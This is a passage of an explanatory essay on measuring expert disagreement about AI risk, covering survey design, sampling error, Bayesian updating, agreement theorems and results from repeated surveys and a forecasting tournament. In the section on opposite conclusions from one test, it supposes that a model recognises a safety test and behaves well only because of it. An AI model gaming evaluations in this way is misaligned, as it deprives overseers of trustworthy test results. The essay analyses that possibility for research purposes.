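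Zhang and colleagues tested for a change in spread between the fresh samples, using forecasts of 18 milestones such as writing a bestselling novel. The average distance between a forecast and the median for its milestone rose from 14 years in 2016 to 80 years in 2019. The rise was not statistically significant, but it was larger and significant when the team measured distance from the mean. One person had answered that it would take 60,000 years for AI to have a 90% chance of routinely proving publishable theorems. That answer accounts for about 61 years of the 66-year rise. Taking logarithms or using the interquartile range would have prevented one answer from having so much influence.

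### Fixed dates and fixed distances

A fixed-date question asks whether an event will happen "by the end of 2030", while a fixed-distance question asks whether it will happen "within five years". Repeating a fixed-date question usually makes experts seem to converge, because each repeat leaves a shorter period for them to disagree about.

The gap between two experts' forecasts for a fixed date can shrink as the date approaches, even if neither changes their mind. Suppose one expert thinks a certain kind of attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, and another thinks it has a 10% chance. At the start of 2026, they put the probability of an attack by the end of 2030 at 4.9% and 41%. If no attack happens and neither changes their view of the yearly risk, at the start of 2030 they will answer 1% and 10%. The gap has shrunk from 36 percentage points to 9. In log-odds it has shrunk only from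 2.6 to 2.4, so using that scale removes most of the problem for rare events.

Forecasts of quantities behave similarly. Two people who disagree about how fast the use of AI at work will grow can't differ much about its level next month, because both know roughly what it is today. This helps explain why Murphy and colleagues' experts differed much less about AI's share of US work hours in 2025 than in 2030.

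Fixed-distance questions always cover the same length of time, but the period moves. "Within five years" means 2026 to 2030 at the first date and 2027 to 2031 a year later. If attackers' tools are improving, the later period may be more dangerous, so an expert's answer could rise even though nothing has surprised them.

The economic survey that Engelberg and colleagues studied collects forecasts every quarter for inflation in the current year and the next, so the forecasts range from one to eight quarters ahead. Researchers can hold the remaining time constant by, for example, comparing current-year forecasts made in the first quarter of different years. They can also follow forecasts for one target year as it approaches. A survey about a named AI model could allow both comparisons by collecting estimates of the risk in the next twelve months and the risk by a fixed date.

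Neither type of question removes the compression that occurs when everyone approaches 0% or 100%. The fresh samples in 2016 and 2019 estimated the chance that, within ten years, AI would correctly group images of objects it had never seen. The middle half of answers ran from 20% to 65% in 2016 and from 90% to 99% in 2019. The range fell from 45 points to 9, but in log-odds it rose from 2.0 to 2.4. (The groups were small, with 19 and 25 people, and the wording had changed slightly.)

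### Small changes in wording

In both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, forecasts of advanced AI depended heavily on whether people were asked for years or for probabilities. In 2019, people who were given probabilities and asked for a number of years forecast much earlier dates than people who were given numbers of years and asked for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe the forecasts as 57% shorter, but their regression coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to about 43%. If a survey switched from one form to the other between rounds, the effect of the switch could easily be larger than any real change of opinion.

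To deal with wording effects, AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year and randomly assigns people to different versions within each year. In 2023 it used three wordings of its question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One mentioned AI advances, one mentioned human inability to control AI, and one added a limit of 100 years. The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Because the assignment was random, researchers can attribute differences between the groups to wording or chance. They can attribute changes over time within one wording to something other than the wording, such as a change in opinion or in the panel.

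The format of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 experiment, people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the researchers showed people the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. That difference is 13.6 in log-odds, about twice the gap between 0.1% and 50%.

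AI Impacts doubts that its respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would more naturally round to 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave answers well above 10%, which this kind of mistake doesn't easily explain. Respondents who had thought a lot about the topic also gave similar or slightly higher estimates. These are good reasons to trust the median, but a researcher measuring disagreement in log-odds should still keep the answer format fixed.

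A change of wording can sometimes explain a shift in only one direction. The 2016 survey asked when each milestone would be feasible, and the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. A milestone can't be achieved before it is feasible, so the new wording could explain a later date but not an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues could therefore rule out the wording as the explanation for the 13 of 18 milestones whose dates moved earlier.

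### A share of votes reported as a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the monthly survey that Murphy and colleagues describe, slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked them what percentage of panellists would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

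In November 2025 a critic raised two objections. The first was that the summary left out the words "best matching". Respondents could not reject all three scenarios, and even the slow one included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Anyone who expected less progress than that still had to assign their votes somewhere. A member of the research team replied that "best matching" was meant to cover such cases, but agreed that the report should include the phrase.

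The second, more serious objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. One panellist may be 51% sure that 30% of colleagues will choose the slow scenario and another 99% sure, but both would answer 30%.

The researcher defended the format by arguing that the panel's later vote gives a vague question a definite answer, so the organisers can reward people for accuracy. An expected vote share is also a probability in one sense, since it equals the chance that a randomly chosen panellist will pick the scenario. But that chance depends on how much the panellists will disagree in 2030, as well as on how much AI will have progressed.

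A hypothetical expert might think there is a 20% chance of progress so dramatic that 95% of the panel will choose "rapid", and an 80% chance that only 5% will. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 23%, the most likely share is 5%, and her probability that progress will be clearly rapid is 20%. She could reasonably enter any of the three, depending on how she reads the question. Colleagues who share her forecasts but read the question differently will give different answers.

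The question can also hide disagreement. Suppose two experts put the chance of rapid progress at 5% and 60%. Both expect 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. If asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", they would answer 17% and 42%, which reduces a gap of 55 points to 25.

The institute accepted the correction and by early December 2025 had changed its announcement and the full report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The data had not changed, but readers could no longer take the spread of those answers as the spread of experts' own probabilities for that scenario.

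### Two surveys a few months apart

Karger and colleagues ran their economic survey from October 2025 to February 2026 and compared its results with those of the same panel, which answered a shortened version in February and early March 2026. The median expert's probability of rapid progress was 10% in their survey and 20% on the panel.

If these had been two rounds of a single survey, they would have appeared to show that experts' expectations had doubled within months. The middle half of answers ran from 5% to 20% in the first survey and from 10% to 30% in the second. The second range is wider in percentage points (20, compared with 15), which suggests more disagreement, but slightly narrower in log-odds (1.4, compared with 1.6), which suggests less.

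Economists made up 57% of Karger and colleagues' sample and 23% of the panel's. This difference in makeup can't explain the whole gap, because the medians for economists alone were also 10% and 20%. The two groups of economists may have differed too, since the panel recruited leading specialists in the economics of AI, while the other survey also included growth specialists and well-known economists from any field. Karger and colleagues suggest that timing may also have mattered. Without matched respondents, nobody can say how much each cause contributed to the gap.

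The two groups of economists were much closer on what rapid progress would do, with median forecasts of 3.3% and 3.0% for US growth in 2030 in that scenario. The median member of the public gave the rapid scenario almost the same probability in both surveys (19% and 20%).

### How much change could be chance?

Even a perfectly run survey gives a slightly different spread of answers each time it draws a fresh sample. Suppose n people answer at each date, their log-odds are normally distributed, and the true spread stays the same. The second standard deviation will then be less than exp(−1.96/√(n − 1)) times the first only about one time in forty.

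With 20 people at each date, that multiplier is 0.64, so researchers can't distinguish a fall of less than about 36% from chance. With 200 people, the limit is about 13%. A survey needs nearly 80 people at each date to distinguish a fall of 20% from chance, and even then it would miss a true fall of that size about half the time. Two separate samples of 20 could not have established a fall of about 25%, like the one in the earlier five-expert example. If extreme answers are more common than a bell curve implies, the limits are even higher.

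A matched panel can detect much smaller changes when people's answers are consistent over time. A sample that happens to disagree more than experts as a whole will tend to do so at both dates, so most of the sampling error cancels. If r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, the multiplier becomes exp(−1.96 × √((1 − r²)/(n − 1))). With a correlation of 0.9, a panel of 20 could detect a fall of about 18%, and a panel of 200 one of about 6%.

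Researchers can avoid relying on a bell curve by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated samples from the data they already have. With a matched panel of 20, they would:

1. Draw 20 people at random from the panel, allowing the same person to come up more than once, and keep each person's two answers together.
2. Calculate the standard deviation at both dates and divide the second by the first.
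3. Repeat this 10,000 times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

If the whole range lies below 1, the fall in disagreement is probably not due to chance. In the ten-person example, the seven who answered twice did not change their answers, so the ratio is 1 in every draw that includes both views, and the bootstrap correctly shows no change. But it can't correct for the three people who did not answer twice, and it becomes unreliable when one or two people account for most of the spread.

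Sampling error also depends on whom the survey is meant to represent. If only 15 people have seen a developer's confidential test results and all 15 answer, there is no sampling error because there is no wider group to generalise to. A fall in the spread of their answers then describes the whole group, although careless or rounded answers can still distort the measurement.

### Rounding and remembering earlier answers

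People tend to give round numbers, which can make small changes in belief look large. Suppose two experts believe 8% and 12% but round to the nearest 5%, so both write 10%. If their beliefs move to 7% and 13%, they write 5% and 15%. The gap between their answers grows by ten points, although the gap between their beliefs grows by only two. Rounding can also hide real changes, since someone who moves from 8% to 12% writes 10% both times. AI Impacts acknowledges that many of its answers of 0% and 1% may stand for much smaller numbers.

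Matched panels also have a problem that fresh samples avoid. People who remember their last answer may stay close to it, either to appear consistent or because thinking the question through again takes effort. This form of anchoring would make both convergence and divergence look smaller than they are. It is likely to be weaker after three years, as in the 2019 study, than after a month.

Hiding people's earlier answers reduces anchoring but adds noise, because someone who has forgotten writing 2% may now write 5% without having learned anything. Researchers can measure the difference by showing only a random half of the panel their previous answers. If the spread of answers changes similarly in both halves, memory probably does not explain the result.

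## Should new test results bring experts closer together?

Suppose a survey avoids all these problems and asks the same experts the same question before and after a developer publishes new test results. Their estimates can move further apart even if they all reason perfectly, so divergence doesn't show that some of them are ignoring the evidence. Convergence doesn't show that they are reasoning well, either.

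### When everyone reads a result the same way

Under Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio. If the result is ten times more probable from a dangerous model than from a safe one, someone who thought the model was 20% likely to be dangerous (odds of 0.25) moves to odds of 2.5, or 71.4%. Everyone who accepts that ratio adds 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, to their log-odds.

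Suppose two experts start at 1% and 20%, and three such results arrive in a row:

| Results so far | First expert | Second expert | Gap, points | Gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% | 19 | 3.21 |
| One | 9.2% | 71.4% | 62 | 3.21 |
| Two | 50.3% | 96.2% | 46 | 3.21 |
| Three | 91.0% | 99.6% | 9 | 3.21 |

The first result more than triples the gap in percentage points, although both experts read it identically.

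Reassuring results have the opposite effect. If the first result had been ten times more probable from a safe model than from an unsafe one, the experts would have moved to 0.1% and 2.4%, and the gap would have shrunk from 19 percentage points to about 2. When most experts consider a hazard unlikely, alarming tests will tend to widen the spread of their estimates in percentage points and reassuring tests will tend to narrow it, even if all the experts interpret every test the same way.

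Multiplying the three likelihood ratios is correct only if each result is independent evidence. Three benchmarks that draw on the same virology questions may provide little more evidence than one, and an expert who thinks so would count the first result in full and almost ignore the others. If two experts both start at 1% and give each result a ratio of 10 on its own, the one who multiplies all three ratios would finish at 91%, while one who counts only the first would finish at 9%.

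### Why a gap in log-odds closes

When experts agree on how strong new evidence is, the gap between their log-odds stays the same, so a narrower gap needs an explanation too. The five experts in the earlier example converged in log-odds because the least worried expert's odds grew about tenfold, while the most worried expert's grew only 1.5-fold. If they followed Bayes' rule, these factors are the likelihood ratios they gave the new results, and the panel converged because its members disagreed about the strength of the evidence, with likelihood ratios that differed almost sevenfold.

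Experts may converge after a result is published simply because some of them had already seen it. Suppose two experts would both put the risk at 5% without the result, but one works for the developer and saw it a month ago. If both give the result a likelihood ratio of 10, the insider is already at 34%. When the developer publishes it, the outsider moves to 34% and the insider doesn't move. Most people who expect evidence to produce agreement probably have this kind of case in mind.

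Experts can also converge because they give too little weight to what they believed before. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) calls this base-rate neglect. In its model, a person who does this shrinks their old log-odds by some fraction before adding the new evidence, and if everyone does it, the gap between them shrinks by the same fraction. Suppose all five experts thought the results were only 1.5 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one, but carried over just 72% of their earlier log-odds. They would answer about 1%, 5%, 15%, 36% and 60%, which is close to their actual second-round answers of 1%, 4%, 15%, 40% and 60%. The organisers can't tell from the answers alone whether the experts made this mistake or really read the evidence differently. They would also have to ask each expert how strong the new results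 were, and whether the expert already knew about them.

Some mistakes in interpreting test results don't change the gap between experts. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If every member of a panel exaggerates a weak test result to the same degree, all their credences will be wrong, but the gaps between them in log-odds will stay the same.

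### Opposite conclusions from one test

Now suppose two experts both start at a 20% probability that a model is dangerous, and the model passes a safety test without a single failure. One expert thinks a perfect result is a third as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so she moves to 7.7%. The other suspects that the model recognised the test and behaved well because of it. He thinks a perfect result is twice as likely from a dangerous model, so he moves to 33.3%. The same result has moved them about 26 percentage points apart.

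Neither of them need have made a mistake. They might agree on all four of these invented chances of a spotless pass:

| | Dangerous model | Safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot recognise tests | 10% | 50% |
| Can recognise tests | 90% | 40% |

(The safe model does slightly worse when it recognises a test because it sometimes comments on the test instead of answering.) Both experts also think dangerous and safe models are equally likely to have this ability, and disagree only about how likely that is. She puts it at 8%, so for her a dangerous model has a 16.4% chance of a spotless pass and a safe model has a 49.2% chance, a ratio of one third. He puts it at 90%, which gives 82% and 41%, a ratio of two.

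More of the same testing would widen the gap between the two experts. After a second spotless pass, her estimate would be about 7% and his would be about 52%. An experiment that established whether the model can recognise tests would close the gap, even though it wouldn't measure danger. Both experts would revise their reading of the first pass, arriving at 36% if the model can recognise tests and 4.8% if it can't.

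Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when two careful reasoners can move in opposite directions like this. In one of their examples, two doctors see the same high cholesterol reading. The reading points to one disease if the patient's blood sugar is low and to another if it is high, so doctors with different hunches about blood sugar can each become surer of a different diagnosis. Jern and colleagues assumed that people agree about how the relevant facts are connected and differ only in their starting probabilities. They proved, for problems with up to three variables, that opposite moves are possible only if something other than the hypothesis has its own influence on the data. That other influence is blood sugar in the doctors' case and test recognition in the case of the two AI experts. If danger alone affected the score, both experts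 would have to move in the same direction.

They also reinterpreted a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each side came away more convinced, which psychologists usually cite as irrational. But a participant might assume that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most researchers disagree with the participant. Such a participant would expect unwelcome findings whether or not they were true, so a welcome finding would be more surprising and deserve more weight. This shows only that the participants could have been reasoning well. *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), by the same three researchers, simulated a class of such models and found polarisation relatively common, but that result depends on the models they chose.

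Stock market studies provide better evidence that professionals interpret the same news differently. Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, studied trading around public announcements and how brokerage analysts revised their earnings forecasts. Neither the trading nor the revisions fitted the standard assumption that everyone interprets an announcement identically. Bamber, Barron and Stober, in *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, later found supporting evidence in analysts' revisions of annual forecasts after quarterly results. Quarterly earnings are a dollar figure that adds directly to the annual total. If professional analysts can't agree on what that figure implies, it would be surprising if AI experts agreed on what a red-team report means.

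*Rational Polarization* argues against the standard Bayesian assumptions, but points out that under them people can't predict which way their own opinion will shift. Someone who expects to be more worried next month should be more worried already. This holds for both experts in the safety test. Before the test, she sees a 43% chance of a spotless pass, which would lower her estimate to 7.7%, and a 57% chance of some other result, which would raise it to 29%. Weighted by probability, these average 20%, where she started. He sees a 49% chance of moving to 33% and a 51% chance of moving to 7%, which also average 20%. Yet both can predict that they will disagree afterwards, whatever the result. An organiser could record that expected disagreement in advance by asking for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that a stated result occurs.

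### What the agreement theorems require

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives the best-known argument that informed people should agree. It proves that two people with the same priors (their probabilities before seeing any evidence) must have the same credences if those credences are common knowledge, even if they don't share their evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

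Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every possible bias equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. The other sees tails and says 1/3. Once they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had seen several tosses and neither knew how many the other had seen, one exchange might not be enough, but further exchanges would eventually lead them to the same estimate.

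Experts assessing an AI model don't meet these conditions. A virologist and an intelligence analyst have different priors because their careers differ, and respondents to an ordinary survey learn at most the group's median. Even knowing each other's estimates wouldn't guarantee agreement. Aumann gives an example in which two people with the same priors know each other's credences, 1/2 and 1/3, and keep them, because the second can't tell whether the first knows his credence. He also observes that people who respect each other still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, and suggests that each may suspect the other of systematic errors. An expert who thinks a colleague's estimate reflects the interests of the colleague's employer has a reason not to move towards it.

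The theorem still matters for panel design. If members see each other's answers between rounds, they may converge without any new test results, because the answers carry information. An organiser who sends out the group's answers and a new evaluation report in the same email won't know which caused any change in their views.

Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that a shared stream of evidence can produce agreement even when priors differ. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) give the condition in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*: two people who watch the same sequence of events will come to agree about its future if they agree on which events are possible, however much they disagree about how probable those events are.

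An expert who truly believes the risk is 0% breaks that condition, because zero odds stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. A more common obstacle is that the theorem requires the two people to observe data indefinitely, as QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains. A developer might publish a dozen results about a model before replacing it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular amount of agreement after a dozen.

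A deeper problem is that the theorem concerns forecasts of further observations. Experts might agree perfectly about how a model will score on its next thousand tests and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show how this can happen when people are even slightly unsure what the observations mean.

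In an AI version of their main example, one expert puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 1/3, and a second puts it at 2/3. The first is almost sure that a dangerous model would fail 70% of a long series of trials and a safe one 30%, give or take a percentage point. The second is almost sure the figures are 75% and 25%. Each allows a tiny chance that the trials are uninformative and that any failure rate could turn up. After many thousands of trials, the failure rate settles at 70%.

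Both experts now expect the same results from the next trials. The first becomes nearly certain that the model is dangerous. The second expected a failure rate of 75% or 25%, so he decides that the trials are uninformative and returns to his initial estimate of 2/3. If the rate had settled at 75%, he would have become nearly certain and she would have returned to 1/3. No failure rate brings them closer than the 33 points that separated them at the start. Before the trials, each was almost sure that only he or she would learn the truth.

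People often sensibly give up on a test because the evidence from it is too strong. Acemoglu and colleagues mention inspectors who look for nuclear residue in a country suspected of having a secret weapons programme. Finding residue at three sites would be close to proof, but finding it at every site they check, in every part of the country, would suggest that the instruments are faulty.

Only some kinds of doubt lead to lasting disagreement. In one standard family of cases, experts still come to agree if they consider large surprises extremely improbable, as under a bell curve, but not if they think the probability of a surprise falls slowly as its size increases. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the doubt is small, the two people's credences can stay close for a long time before they separate. So a panel that converges over its first few rounds of results may diverge later.

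### Do experts change their minds too much?

Disagreement may change partly because people overreact to each piece of news and then correct themselves. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) develop a test for this that needs only a record of each person's credences. Researchers can use it without knowing the right answer or even what the news was, which makes it attractive for studying catastrophic risks, where the event may never happen.

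The test compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, with the fall in their uncertainty. Uncertainty at credence p is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes/no event. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, call today's credence p and tomorrow's q. Such a person can't expect their credence to rise or fall on average, so the average of q must be p. The average of (q − p)² and the average fall from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q) then both equal the average of q² minus p².

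Suppose an expert raises her risk estimate from 20% to 50% after an alarming test, then lowers it back to 20% after a reassuring one. Her movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, but her uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 both before and after the two tests.

This one path proves nothing, because the rule is about averages and evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. In an example from the 2019 draft, a perfect reasoner starts at 50% and receives two signals, each of which is right 75% of the time. In three cases out of eight, the signals conflict. The reasoner moves to 75% or 25% and then returns to 50%, which gives movement of 0.125 and no fall in uncertainty. In the other five, the signals agree, and uncertainty falls by 0.16 with movement of only 0.085. Averaged over all eight cases, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.1.

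If an expert made the same round trip on many unrelated questions, no such cases would balance it, and the pattern would be strong evidence of overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take 17 trips from 20% to 50% and back. A single path is strong evidence on its own only if it is extreme. By one of their formulas, a perfect reasoner who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of ever accumulating movement above 2.18, which would take 13 of these round trips on one question.

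Augenblick and Rabin tried the test on 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Careless answers also add movement, but Augenblick and Rabin consider it implausible that they explain the whole excess, because the answers would typically have to be off by 13 percentage points at a credence of 50%. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. These forecasts were about world affairs, but they suggest that some members of a panel on AI risk would habitually revise their forecasts too much, and that the panel could identify them from their record.

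A panel on one AI model would struggle to produce enough data. If fifty experts go from 20% to 50% and back because a developer published a result and then withdrew it, they are all responding to the same two pieces of news, so their forecasts shouldn't be counted as fifty independent paths. Augenblick and Rabin adjusted their error estimates for this kind of overlap even though they had nearly 300 events. The test also can't detect an expert who ignores the results, since a credence that never changes has no movement and no fall in uncertainty.

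Changes in small probabilities are even harder to measure. An expert who goes from 0.1% to 1% and back has changed her odds tenfold twice, but her movement is only 0.00016, about a thousandth of the movement of an expert who goes from 20% to 50% and back. Augenblick and Rabin describe an alternative that measures uncertainty by entropy, a logarithmic formula from information theory, and gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. In that version, the smaller swing produces about a twentieth as much movement as the larger one.

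## What have repeated surveys and forecasting panels found?

Most published numbers on how much experts disagree about AI risk come from three projects: a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a forecasting tournament in 2022, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025. All three cover AI in general over years or decades, not one named model over months. Their organisers have published many medians but few measures of spread, and a median can't show whether experts agree more than they used to.

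### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts emails its surveys to people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which went to authors from two conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all the questions, and the 2023 and 2024 surveys went to authors from six venues.

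| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 points |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% | 18.3% | – |

The last three columns concern the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline. For an older question, first used in 2016, respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

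Extinction estimates varied very widely in both 2022 and 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report an interquartile range of 19 points in both years and a standard deviation that rose only from 22.1 to 23 points. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculates that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%.

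The spread of opinion hardly changed between the two surveys, even though the period included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety. However, a modest change could easily have gone undetected, because only 149 people answered this version of the question in 2022. Even if the answers followed a bell curve, chance alone could raise or lower the standard deviation by about 12%. The actual answers are much more lopsided, which makes the margin wider.

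An interquartile range in percentage points also barely reflects differences among people who think the risk is small. A range of 19 points could run from 1% to 20%, a width of 3.2 in log-odds, or from 0.1% to 19.1%, a width of 5.5. The individual answers from 2023 are public, so researchers could calculate that year's spread in log-odds once they decided how to treat answers of 0%.

Charts of the averages can make opinions look as if they are converging when they aren't. The margin of error around the mean shrank by about two thirds between 2022 and 2023, simply because nine times as many people answered. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower band for 2023 in their chart of expected dates for human-level AI reflects the bigger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging".

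The older question shows a different trend over the same period. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, that drop is too large to attribute to sampling error. The median stayed at 5%, so the change came mostly from people with high estimates. That suggests a narrower spread in percentage points, but Grace and colleagues don't report the standard deviation for this question. The two questions could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether researchers were converging.

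### The doubled median of 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That count excludes respondents who were invited by mistake. The median extinction estimate rose from 5% to 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

A small shift in answers was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%, because people mostly answer in round numbers and the median jumps to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers answered at least 10%, depending on which of three wordings they saw. Weighted by the number of people who saw each wording, the overall share was between 44% and 48%. In 2024 it was 51%. That is a rise of three to seven percentage points, about three of which could be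 due to sampling error alone. The mean across all three wordings rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

Portfolio also reports that 26% of respondents gave an estimate of at least 25%, which puts the upper quartile at 25% or higher. The article does not report the lower quartile or the standard deviation, so its figures show a modest rise in worry but not whether disagreement rose or fell.

Researchers' expectations about timing changed much more than their estimates of extinction risk. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median extinction estimate stayed the same. In the 2024 survey, the date was 2042. The extinction question has no deadline, so someone who thinks advanced AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster whenever it arrives has no reason to change that estimate when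 the expected date changes.

Concern about misuse also changed little. In 2023, 73% of researchers thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. In 2024, the share was between 69% and 72%.

The researchers also remained split on how fast AI should progress. In 2023, 38% said that faster global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 27% preferred the current speed and 35% preferred slower progress. In 2024 the shares were 34%, 29% and 34%. Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

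### The people who don't reply

Between 79% and 90% of the researchers invited to these surveys did not respond. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to respond, the estimates will be too high.

AI Impacts replies that the 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", so most people decided whether to open the survey without knowing it would ask about extinction. It also reports that only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. After a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate, the team offered everyone $50, which should help attract people with no special interest in the subject. Professional safety researchers probably did reply more often, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so there can't have been many safety researchers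 among them.

Respondents who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about AI's impacts also gave a median extinction estimate of 5%. This is the best evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the headline median, since it stays the same without them.

This argument convincingly defends the median, but not the standard deviation. Suppose 90% of researchers put the risk at 5% and the other 10% put it at 50%. The true standard deviation is 13.5 percentage points. If the worried researchers are twice as likely to reply, they make up 18% of the sample, and the standard deviation rises to 17.4 points while the median stays at 5%. A change in who replies could therefore look like growing disagreement, and the response rate has fallen with every survey.

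Strong self-selection can greatly change a survey's average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before it started, they answered nearly the same extinction question as the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience's average was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The wording, the answer bands and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are not a random sample.

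The 2024 survey probably includes too few staff of frontier AI companies, according to its authors, because AI Impacts invites people who publish at certain venues, and those companies publish there less and less. Their staff are the people most likely to have seen unpublished test results. Having too few of them matters little for measuring academic opinion, but a lot for studying how test results affect disagreement.

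### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the probability of human extinction and lesser catastrophes from AI, nuclear war and other causes. The Forecasting Research Institute organised it. The experts came from several fields, and 29 AI specialists answered the question about extinction caused by AI. Their medians were far above the superforecasters':

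| AI causes human extinction by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Gap, points | 0.02 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed most about extinction risk by 2100 when the gap is measured in percentage points, but most about 2030 when it is measured as a ratio. The AI experts thought extinction by 2030 was 200 times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups thought it was extremely improbable, so this difference has little effect on expected deaths, but it shows that they had very different ideas of how a near-term disaster might happen, or of what "extremely improbable" means.

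Individual forecasters differed from one another far more than the groups did. The superforecasters' highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate, and several people answered exactly zero. The AI experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two much lower answers. Their estimates for 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude. Superforecasters also disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war, where forecasters can count weapons and study past crises.

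Differences of several orders of magnitude between very small estimates are hard to interpret. Nobody has the experience to tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a trillion, and a forecaster who types nine zeros instead of six may have no specific reason. A standard deviation in log-odds would depend heavily on those extra zeros. The disagreement between someone at 0.1% and someone at 90% is more informative, because they would support very different policies.

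Participants read background information, including any earlier expert estimates, and argued with each other before giving their final forecasts. Few changed their minds much. The table shows final forecasts, so the eightfold gap for 2100 remained after the discussion. The tournament therefore compares forecasts over months instead of years, but participants mainly received arguments during that time, not new test results. More structured forms of debate might reduce disagreement more.

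### Has either side proved more accurate?

Many of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved, and in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of the forecasts' accuracy. One finding, repeated in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, was that the superforecasters and the domain experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

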